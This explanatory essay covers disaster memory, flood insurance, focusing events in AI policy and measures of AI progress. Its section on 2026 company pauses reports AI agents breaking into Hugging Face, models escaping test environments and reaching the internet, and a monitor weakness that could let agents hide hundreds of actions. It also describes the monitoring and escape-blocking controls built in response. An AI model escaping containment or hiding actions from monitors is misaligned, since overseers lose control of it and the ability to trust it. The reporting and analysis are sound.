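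In this example, the homeowner judges her risk most accurately just after the flood, when she is alarmed. She underestimates it beforehand and again once she grows calm. Gallagher thinks that forgetting old floods probably leads people to buy too little insurance, though some of those who respond to distant floods on television may buy too much.

Gallagher assumed that flood risks stayed constant between 1958 and 2007, in line with the official maps, and he found no sign that a flood in one year made another more likely in the next. If the risk had been changing, forgetting old floods would have been sensible, because old records would have been a poorer guide to the current risk.

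### Why people drop their policies

Gallagher accepts that his results fit two explanations equally well. Homeowners may forget a flood, or they may remember it if asked but seldom think about it once it is out of the news. The second explanation is closer to the availability heuristic, and the response to television coverage is a reason to take it seriously.

Some of the people who saw the flood also move away. Between 1980 and 2007, an average of 5.5% of a county's residents were new each year. If newcomers ignored the flood and everyone else kept their policies, about 60% of the rise (0.945^9) would remain after nine years, so replacement alone can't explain the fade. But newcomers could also contribute to it by knowing less of the local flood history. Gallagher simulated residents who knew only about floods since their arrival, and many versions of this model fitted the data without assuming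 that anyone forgets. In the model, a resident who knows about only a few years reacts strongly to a flood, then quickly lowers her estimate of the risk as dry years pass. The direct evidence is mixed. Insurance fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, but the response to a flood did not differ significantly between counties with many arrivals and counties with few.

Insurance rules are another cause. Homeowners who accept certain federal disaster grants must keep flood insurance for at least three years. Kousky argued in 2017 that this requirement produced most of the rise in coverage after hurricanes. In her data, that rise also disappeared after three years.

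Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, tested this using Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of New York in October 2012. They compared the official flood zone, where the yearly chance of flooding is at least 1%, with the strip of land within 250 metres of it. Sandy flooded 87% of buildings in the zone and 32% of those in the strip.

| | Inside the flood zone | Within 250 metres of it |
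|---|---|---|
| Policies per 100 buildings in a typical neighbourhood, 2010 | 76 | 26 |
| Estimated extra policies in 2013, for a neighbourhood wholly in that area | 290 | 94 |
| How long the rise lasted | Three years | At least nine years |

Between 50% and 70% of the rise in insurance coverage inside the zone came from a cheap three-year policy for aid recipients. When it expired, recipients needed to buy ordinary insurance at a much higher price to stay covered, and most didn't. Their views of the risk may never have changed, or may have changed too little to justify the higher price.

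Outside the zone, insurance was optional and ordinary policies were cheap. Many of these homeowners had probably assumed that homes outside the zone were safe, so being flooded told them something new about their risk. In *Learning from experience*, the published version of the study, Petkov and Ortega (2025) conclude that people in the strip whose homes flooded for the first time raised their estimates of the risk and kept them raised.

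The three-year rule can't explain all of the fading. Choi and colleagues found that coverage also faded where insurance was voluntary, and viewers in dry communities had no grant conditions to satisfy. The evidence from Sandy also comes from one extraordinary storm in one city. But part of the decline in national figures that looks like fading memory is probably due to the three-year deadline, and the New York results suggest that precautions last longer when a disaster teaches people something new.

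### Driving instead of flying

Even a short-lived precaution can do harm if it exposes people to a different danger. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared American road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with those in the same months of the previous five years. He estimated that about 350 more people had died than expected, more than had been aboard the four hijacked planes. Driving had increased, especially on rural interstate highways, and he argued that people afraid to fly had driven instead. In a 2006 follow-up, he estimated about 1,500 extra deaths over twelve months, after which road deaths returned to their usual level.

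The average death rate on American roads was then about 1.5 per 100 million miles, so 350 extra deaths would require some 23 billion extra miles, about 3% of what Americans drive in three months. Critics doubted that fear of flying had added that much traffic. Su and colleagues (2009) argued that the increase in fatal crashes was concentrated in the Northeast, nearest the attacks, where police also cited more drivers for alcohol or drugs. They attributed the increase to stress. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 that deaths had increased most in the regions where driving had increased most. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) estimated a larger toll than Gigerenzer, up to 2,300 deaths, but blamed inconvenient airport security as well as fear.

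The extra road deaths are better established than their cause. If people drove because airports had become slow, they weren't misjudging the danger of flying. Gigerenzer's warning still applies to any precaution, because avoiding a vivid danger helps only if the alternative is safer.

### What AI companies stopped and restarted in 2026

AI companies also took precautions after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the first measures. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) cover the later ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives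 the restart date, 28 August. In the table, reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

| Date | Company | Precaution | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI | Stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Restored a restricted route fairly quickly, then reviewed each project; many Astra projects still on hold on 18 August |
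| August | Anthropic | Stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Both running again by 31 August under new rules |
| August | Anthropic | Stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks | Most running again by 31 August, some still on hold |
| By 18 August | OpenAI | Stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Lasted two weeks |
| By 18 August | OpenAI | Put its largest planned training run on hold | Restarted 28 August |
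| 20 September | OpenAI | Stopped training and internal use of its most advanced models after one gained limited internet access | Resumed 1 October, with internet access barred |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January | In force, and Anthropic may extend it |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones | In force, and Anthropic may lengthen it |

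Two of Anthropic's largest measures are missing because they came before the incidents. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and that spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated them only after repairs. Anthropic evidently started to worry before it had a memorable example.

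Several measures outlasted the pauses. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. Anthropic built a filter that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. The company also asked outside testers to have each model try to break out, under close supervision, before they begin a test. In September Anthropic reported that it had added pre-release tests for the behaviour seen in the incidents, including a badly configured hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules.

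### Repair or forgetting

Forgetting at the rate in the flood example can't explain why OpenAI paused for only 11 days after such a serious failure. At that rate, its staff would have forgotten less than 1% of the lesson by the end of the pause (1 − 0.8^(11/365)).

The flood model also assumes that people can't change the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that its makers' choices determine much of the danger. If he is right, a company that has fixed a fault needs the precaution less. Gallagher considered a similar explanation, that communities dropped insurance because they had built flood defences. He thought this unlikely, because most large projects were finished before 1980 and insurance rose and fell in the same way after the next flood.

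There is some evidence of repair. Before restarting in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their enclosures and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it then fixed the flaws. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a smaller, similar case. The company suspended internal access to a long-running model that had misbehaved in ways its tests hadn't covered, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access.

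But repairs can be incomplete. The September escape came after the August improvements, and finding many flaws is also a reason to suspect that others remain. METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

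Commercial pressure is a more plausible explanation than forgetting. UNN points out that Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, and attributes the difference to investors and competitors. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would otherwise have begun or when it does begin. It adds that the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The post concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so some delay is probably real. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay.

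Pauses also have downsides of the kind Gigerenzer described. OpenAI wrote in August that it was moving safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first, which suggests the shutdown had interrupted some of the research meant to make its models safer.

It is too early to look for fading. By the end of November, four and a half months after the break-in, a memory that loses a fifth of its weight each year would still have about 92% of it, and polls in October hadn't shown public concern falling. If the companies do become careless, the first sign will probably be something other than a restart, perhaps OpenAI monitoring a smaller share of its models' work to save computation, or Anthropic granting exceptions to the 14-day wait. The temptation to relax precautions will grow if the monitors work, because staff will have fewer incidents to remember.

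The companies would be justified in some of their discounting of old incidents. Unlike the river in Gallagher's model, an AI system changes every few months, and a flaw in a retired system may be weak evidence about its successor. It is safer for monitoring to continue until someone gives a reason to stop it. Gallagher similarly suggests flood insurance policies that last several years or renew automatically, so that homeowners stay insured after they stop thinking about the river.

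## AI milestones, public opinion and government policy

Governments often pass protective laws soon after a disaster, while people can still picture it, and these laws can keep protecting people after they stop thinking about the danger. Political scientists call a disaster that prompts such laws a focusing event. Politicians and journalists have credited several AI milestones with a similar effect, including a Go match in 2016 and the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, but some of the policies that followed were already under way.

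### From event to law

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984, after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described policymaking as three largely independent streams: the problems that worry people, the solutions that experts and campaigners already favour, and politics, including the national mood and who holds office. When the three come together, a window opens for new policy, usually briefly. A focusing event can open one by drawing attention to a problem. His examples included disasters, policymakers' personal experiences, and symbols that suddenly catch on, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine.

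Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, would reserve the term "focusing event" for sudden, harmful and unexpected events. His 1997 definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote in full in *During Disaster*, also requires the event to be fairly rare, to concentrate its harm on one place or community, and to become known to policymakers and the public almost simultaneously. An event that only suggests future harm can qualify. Birkland calls qualifying events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand whether they will change anything.

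The availability heuristic helps explain how an event gets attention. Cars kill far more people than planes, but a plane crash kills many people in one place on one day. In Kingdon's interviews, even transport experts mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego the previous autumn and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago.

Public attention leads to a law only when somebody uses it and a proposal is ready. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil on the Alaskan coast, and television showed the oiled wildlife. Environmental groups then testified to Congress more often and named the spill, while oil companies testified less often and talked about spills in general. Congress had been deadlocked over oil pollution for years, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

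Most events have much less effect. DeLeo and colleagues compared case counts from disease outbreaks between 1995 and 2020 with mentions in the *New York Times* and in the record of speeches in Congress. Only SARS and COVID-19 had a statistically significant effect on both, though swine flu infected vastly more people than SARS. They also cite research suggesting that a window for policy change seldom opens after a single event and tends to open as experience of a problem accumulates.

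Birkland now thinks that people attach whatever meaning suits them to a large event. He considers his earlier account, in which a disaster brings its real causes into focus and policymakers learn from it, incomplete. The September 2001 hijackers carried weapons through airport checkpoints and entered cockpits with weak doors. Congress dealt with both problems, but its most immediate response was the Patriot Act, a bundle of criminal-justice measures, most of which the political right had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year later. DeLeo and colleagues add that passing a law after a disaster isn't proof of learning, since many such laws only give more money to existing programmes.

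People can also credit an event with a change that was already happening. Birkland cites the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones, who found that support for nuclear power had collapsed by 1974. Yet many people believe that the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 destroyed the American nuclear industry.

Birkland based his theory of focusing events on oil spills, earthquakes and crashes, but many AI milestones are achievements that companies plan and publicise. His definition excludes these, because the main players in a field can arrange them to their own advantage. Kingdon's broader definition fits them better, because a computer that beats a champion can become a symbol, as the CAT scanner did. Achievements are also likely to mobilise different people than disasters, which tend to lead victims and their supporters to ask for rules. Companies and researchers tend to ask for money after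 a rival's success.

### A Go match in Seoul

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game Go. Two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye announced that the government would spend 1 trillion won, about $860 million, on AI over five years. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quotes her as calling the country "ironically lucky", because it had learned from the "AlphaGo shock" how much AI mattered while there was still time to act. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* also describes the country's AI strategy as a response to soaring public attention.

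The table shows what Korean officials and researchers were doing before and after the match. The early entries come from 김's *인공지능 동향분석과 국가차원 정책제언* ("Trend analysis and national policy for artificial intelligence", 2016); 中国新闻网's *AlphaGo获胜影响大 韩新设专门小组总管人工智能* ("AlphaGo's win has a big impact, and South Korea sets up a team to run AI", 2016); and ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* covers the president's announcement. The later entries come from 이, a researcher at a state institute for science planning; SPRI, a Korean software policy institute; and Global Trade Alert, which tracks government support for industry.

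| Date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 February | 김 submits an article proposing a national AI policy |
| 7–13 March | A new five-person AI team at the science ministry starts work |
| 9–15 March | AlphaGo plays Lee Sedol |
| 14 March | The trade ministry announces a rise in yearly research funding for robots, self-driving cars and drones, from 13 billion to 20 billion won |
| 17 March | Park announces 1 trillion won over five years and a new council on research strategy |
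| 10 August | The council chooses AI as a national project, worth 768 billion won |
| October | A privately founded AI research institute opens, with the state funding its main projects |
| 27 December | The government allots 134.8 billion won to research on intelligent information technology |

The idea of an "intelligent information society" came before the match. ETNews reported that the science ministry had "decided to speed up" its work on it, so the work must already have begun. A newsletter from NIA, a government information agency, listed its events for March and already called 2016 the first year of that society. In 2013 the science ministry had announced that Korea's quiz champion in 2017 would be a computer.

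The five-person team is a good example of how an event can get too much credit. Officials had probably planned the team before AlphaGo's first game, although the Chinese report presents it as a response to AlphaGo's three straight wins. The third win came on Saturday 12 March, and the team had started that same week. Ministries rarely choose and transfer staff in a day or two.

It is harder to tell how much of the money was new. *South Korea Commits $863 Million To AI Research After AlphaGo 'Shock'*, a Slashdot post by schwit1, cites a report that left unclear whether the sum was new or the government had already allocated it to AI. Of the trade ministry's 20 billion won a year, 13 billion was existing spending, so only 35% was new. According to 이, once the government had promised large sums for AI, ministries and companies competed fiercely for them, and some presented existing projects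 as AI. This would make AI spending seem to grow even if the work stayed the same.

There is also evidence that the match mattered. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says in the NZ Herald that the government "didn't pay much attention to" AI before the match. According to the Chinese report, the large AI plan was expected in April, but it came out in March. AlphaGo probably brought the announcement forward by at least a few weeks and gave the president a reason to make it herself. It may well have increased the sum too, but only the ministry's draft budget from February could show by how much.

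### China's "Sputnik moment"

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, a Chinese player then ranked first in the world at Go. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor and former Google China head Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 alarmed Americans into spending more on science.

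However, China already had an AI plan a year before Ke Jie's defeat. SPRI lists a three-year plan that several Chinese ministries issued in May 2016. AlphaGo could have influenced this plan too, since the match in Seoul had taken place two months earlier. But the plan was part of a programme called "Internet Plus", which the government had launched in 2015 with AI among its priorities, before AlphaGo had beaten any top player.

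SPRI's list also shows other governments planning for AI. Japan set up a council on AI strategy in April 2016. The White House published two reports on AI that October and another in December, even though AlphaGo had not defeated an American champion. The most likely common cause is rapid progress in machine learning, which made AlphaGo possible and gave governments a reason to plan. AlphaGo's victories could still have made China's 2017 plan more ambitious or helped its supporters get funding.

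Sputnik is a better comparison than people who speak of a "Sputnik moment" may intend, because it made an existing programme much more urgent and much better funded. The American government had already announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT launched, so ChatGPT can't have caused the law. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for, such as hiring or policing, and a model with many uses doesn't fit that scheme well. National governments had noticed this problem before ChatGPT appeared. The position they adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch, already had a section on general-purpose AI, but it left most of the details for later.

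The rules grew much more specific over the next year. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the makers of large models. The final law, which came into force in August 2024, requires companies to document their general-purpose models and places extra duties on those that pose "systemic" risks, which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. ChatGPT is a plausible cause of the added detail, though GPT-4 and several public warnings about AI also arrived during that year. The European case is easier to judge than the Korean one because readers can compare drafts from before and after the launch.

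DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day because investors worried that good models might need fewer chips than they had thought. The cost figure that alarmed them, about $5.6 million for the final training run of an earlier model, had been public since December, but few people outside the industry had paid attention to it.

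Governments reacted to DeepSeek within days, using measures they had used before. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app, much as it had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Australia banned the app from government devices, and members of the US Congress introduced a bill to do the same. Congress had passed a similar ban on TikTok in 2022.

Other policies only look like responses. President Trump presented Stargate, a plan by private companies to build data centres worth up to $500 billion, on 21 January, and signed an order to remove barriers to AI development on 23 January. Both came after R1's release but before the stock market fell, and an investment as large as Stargate can't be arranged in a day. Someone who remembers only that these events happened in the same fortnight could easily put them in the wrong order.

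### After the break-ins of 2026

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the other cases, because they did harm and no company had staged them for publicity. But three of the four best-known American measures against AI risk that autumn had begun before the break-ins.

California passed its law on leading AI developers in 2025. New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, but Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reported it as final in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed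 the Hugging Face incident.

The voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September is the only one of the four that could be a response to the break-ins. Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax, so his position seems to have changed. But he signed soon after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, so it is hard to separate their influence from that of the break-ins. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Internal controls might include better isolation of agents during tests, the safeguard that failed in July. Auditors and board committees are common remedies after all kinds of corporate scandals, so in Kingdon's terms the solutions existed before the problem.

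### Public opinion in Switzerland and Sweden

A milestone could also affect policy through the national mood. American polls hardly moved after the 2026 break-ins, but Swiss surveys from before and after ChatGPT's release found a clear change. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, weighting both groups to match the Swiss population. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner, stop a patient's treatment or grant a loan, or whether a news story is fake.

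| Answer, averaged over the seven decisions | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI decision is not acceptable at all | 24% | 30% |
| An AI decision is definitely acceptable | 13% | 10% |
| Only a human should decide | 18% | 26% |

Acceptance fell significantly for four or five of the seven decisions (Baumann and colleagues give both numbers). People with university degrees hardly changed their views, while those with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five decisions, but men's fell significantly only for loans.

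None of the decisions involved a chatbot, but Baumann and colleagues suggest that the boom may have changed what people understood by "AI". They had told participants to think of existing systems and not of film characters such as Skynet, but they can't be sure that everyone did. If "AI" made people think of a shopping website's recommendations in 2022 and of a fluent chatbot that makes things up in 2023, their answers could have changed even if the systems that assess prisoners had not.

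Opinion can also seem to change because different people are speaking, as may have happened when newcomers joined the Metaculus forecasts in 2022. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) treats the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event and analyses 3.8 million tweets about it from the first two months. The tone became more critical over time, mainly because sceptics joined the conversation rather than because early enthusiasts changed their minds. People with technical skills such as programming tended to join early and be positive, while people whose jobs depend on writing tended to join later and be sceptical. A politician who looked only at the overall tone would think that the public had turned against ChatGPT.

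Newspaper opinion pages show who tries to use the attention AI receives. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 74 opinion pieces about AI in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. The number rose sharply from January 2023, and most of the extra pieces about risk concerned immediate problems such as bias or lost jobs. University researchers wrote 31 of the 74, more than twice as many as politicians. Politicians mostly didn't mention risk, and neither they nor computer scientists wrote about long-term dangers such as human extinction. The mathematicians' pieces on those dangers were all by one person.

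This was a change for Sweden, where voters had followed their parties' views on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s, according to earlier research cited by Bruinsma and colleagues. Academics seem to have led the debate on AI, while the rules came from the European Union. But 74 articles are a small sample, editors choose whose opinion pieces to publish, and politicians who say little in newspapers may be working on AI in committee.

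### Why before and after isn't enough

The Swiss survey is unusually good evidence of a change in opinion, because both groups answered the same questions. It still can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, as Baumann and colleagues accept. With one survey before an event and one after it,

observed change = effect of the event + effect of everything else in between + difference between the samples

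Between the two surveys, OpenAI also released GPT-4, prominent researchers called for a pause in AI development, and Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks, collapsed. The collapse may have affected people's trust in institutions that use computers to make loan decisions. Weighting makes the samples more alike in age, language and education, but not necessarily in interest in technology.

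With only two surveys, researchers also can't tell whether a trend was already under way. The share of people who called AI decisions completely unacceptable rose by about six points in a year and a half. If it had already been rising by four points a year, the whole change would have happened without ChatGPT. An earlier survey, from 2020 for example, would show whether it had. Better still, researchers could ask the same people about AI every month, along with a question that ChatGPT shouldn't affect, such as whether they trust the police. If the answers on AI changed within weeks of the launch and the answers on the police didn't, ChatGPT would be a much more likely cause.

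### A cause or a convenient occasion

Governments now act on AI so often that some policy will follow almost any release. Suppose that a government takes a notable step on AI once every three months on average, at random times. The chance that at least one step falls in the month after a particular release is

1 − e^(−1/3) ≈ 28%

The chance that at least one of ten such governments acts in that month is 1 − e^(−10/3), or about 96%. A journalist looking for a policy that followed the release will nearly always find one, even if every government ignored it.

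Documents from before an event are the best evidence of whether it caused a policy or was only the occasion for it. A dated draft, budget or parliamentary timetable shows what a government would probably have done anyway, so the event can explain at most the differences between that plan and the final policy. For Korea, a draft budget from before the AlphaGo match would be better evidence than speeches about AlphaGo.

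Where no draft survives, a comparison with other countries can help. If Korean spending on AI research had grown by 50% in the year after the AlphaGo match and Japanese spending by 30%, the 20-point difference would be a better estimate of the match's effect than the 50%. The estimate would still be rough, because news of the match reached Japan too, and the two countries differ in other ways.

Researchers should also start with a list of milestones rather than a list of laws. Birkland admits that scholars tend to study fields where disasters happen often, and people who write about AI tend to pick the milestones that governments noticed. GPT-3 belongs on the list whether or not governments noticed it, because it moved forecasters' dates by many years in 2020.

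Officials' own explanations of why a plan went ahead are weaker evidence than they seem, because a famous Go match is easier to remember than a budget meeting. The minutes of that meeting, written before the match was decided, don't have this problem.

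## Replacing remembered cases with counts and trends

Forecasters can also use records in place of memory. Several organisations already publish records of AI progress, but forecasters mostly have to build their own for AI harms.

### A steady index and uneven reactions

A single test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many tests. Epoch AI fits a curve to each test that gives the score to expect from a model of a given ability:

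expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The parameter *a* measures how sharply scores rise with ability. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 140 and *a* = 0.3. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index goes from 50% to 95% on the test, but one that improves from 150 to 160 gains less than five percentage points. Anyone who followed only that test would think progress had stalled.

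The index's units are arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and earlier scores can shift by a few points when it refits the index. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It later scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, a gain of about 16 points a year since GPT-5.

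Reactions to individual releases have been much less even.

| Release | Index score | Best score before it | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | 130.0 | General AI median on Metaculus a year earlier after o1 and o3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value in a day |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.5 | Many people called it a flop |

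Thirteen models took the lead on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, each beating the last by 2.2 points on average, so GPT-5's gain of 2.5 points was ordinary. DeepSeek-R1 never led, though investors were reacting to its cost, which the index doesn't measure. From December 2024 to December 2025 the best score rose by 12.4 points, close to the trend. Over roughly the same period, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI shifted to a date more than two years later.

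Reasoning models brought a real jump in ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to scores on four measures of ability. On three of them, the best fit gave reasoning models a separate line that started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three consist largely of mathematics and programming problems, which companies can easily train models on and whose answers a computer can check.

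An average over many tests can also miss something that matters to users. The index put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, three points below Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out six days earlier. The next month Karpathy tried the new AI agents and compared the change in programming to an earthquake. He may have overreacted, or the index may give too little weight to the long, practical tasks that programmers care about.

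### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizons are closer to practical work. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and gives each model six attempts at every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the curve that it then fits to the results, which amounts to

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

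METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This trend is easier to measure than the horizon at any one time. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

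The newest point is the least certain because the strongest models solve most of the tasks. In January 2026 METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. There were too few tasks that long to show where the model's success rate fell to 50%. METR (2026) also estimated that errors in the human completion times might have inflated the best models' horizons, and that correcting them could cut those horizons by about 30%, with a range of 0 to 60%.

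New tasks fix saturation but make old and new scores harder to compare. After the January change, METR's estimates for the same models moved mainly because of the different tasks and random noise. A forecaster who compares one model's old score with another's new one can see progress, or a slowdown, that never happened. She should compare only scores from the same version. METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, in an update whose title describes abilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

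Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A trend can also become a vivid event. On 20 February 2026, METR added two new models to its chart. Five days later, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the results had "turned the dial from feverish to panicked". On 3 March, METR corrected a calculation error that had affected the measurements.

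Time horizons on software tasks don't apply to other kinds of work. METR (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at and operating a computer screen. The November update added open-ended tasks, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

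In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete with data from inside companies. AI succeeded 80% of the time on research tasks that took people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the field could be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. Naam also inferred the benchmark figures from index scores, since METR hadn't measured the models.

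### Dividing incidents by use

Road safety statistics divide deaths by miles driven, but news reports of AI incidents rarely give a comparable rate. Suppose newspapers report 200 serious failures by AI agents in one year and 400 in the next, while people use agents a billion times and then three billion times. Reports per million uses fall from 0.2 to 0.13, a drop of a third. Someone who hears of twice as many failures will probably think that agents have become more dangerous.

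The trend in reported failures may differ from the true trend if reporters are missing more of the failures than before. If newspapers reported 0.2 failures per million uses in the first year, and that was 10% of all failures, the true rate was 2 per million (0.2 ÷ 0.1). Estimating the second year's true rate requires knowing what share of failures newspapers reported that year, which depends on how much effort reporters made.

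| Share reported in the second year | Failures per million uses | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 | Up a third |
| 10% | 1.3 | Down a third |
| 20% | 0.7 | Down two thirds |

A news database doesn't show what share of all failures it includes, but researchers can estimate that share by comparing two independent lists of incidents. If newspapers list 200 failures, company records list 100, and 40 appear on both, then newspapers reported 40% of the failures in the company records. If they also reported 40% of all failures, there were about 500 in total. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The estimate will be too low if spectacular failures are more likely to appear on both lists, as they usually are.

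The choice of denominator matters too. A one-line question to a chatbot and an agent working unsupervised for eight hours both count as one use. If most of the growth in use comes from trivial questions, failures per use will fall even if agents are no safer. Failures per hour of unsupervised work would be a better measure of how dangerous agents are, and failures per deployment would suit a company deciding whether to install one.

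Changes in small counts can easily be due to chance. If reports rise from four to eight, the difference has a standard error of about √(4 + 8) ≈ 3.5. The total number of failures also matters to people who deal with the victims, and it can rise while the rate falls. In the example, it doubles if the share reported stays at 10%.

### Writing the rule down first

A forecaster can still read whatever she likes into a trend after the fact. Before a release, she can prevent this by writing down which results would change her forecast and by how much.

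Suppose she gives short timelines a 20% chance and is waiting for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Epoch AI's trend predicted a score of 165.3 for a new leading model on that date, with a 90% range from 162.0 to 170.8, based on data Epoch collected on 1 September. She writes down how likely each kind of result would be if timelines are short and if they are long, then uses the odds formula to update her forecast.

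| Astra's index score | Probability if timelines are short | Probability if timelines are long | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 162.0 | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| 162.0 to 170.8 | 83% | 91% | 19% |
| Above 170.8 | 15% | 3% | 56% |

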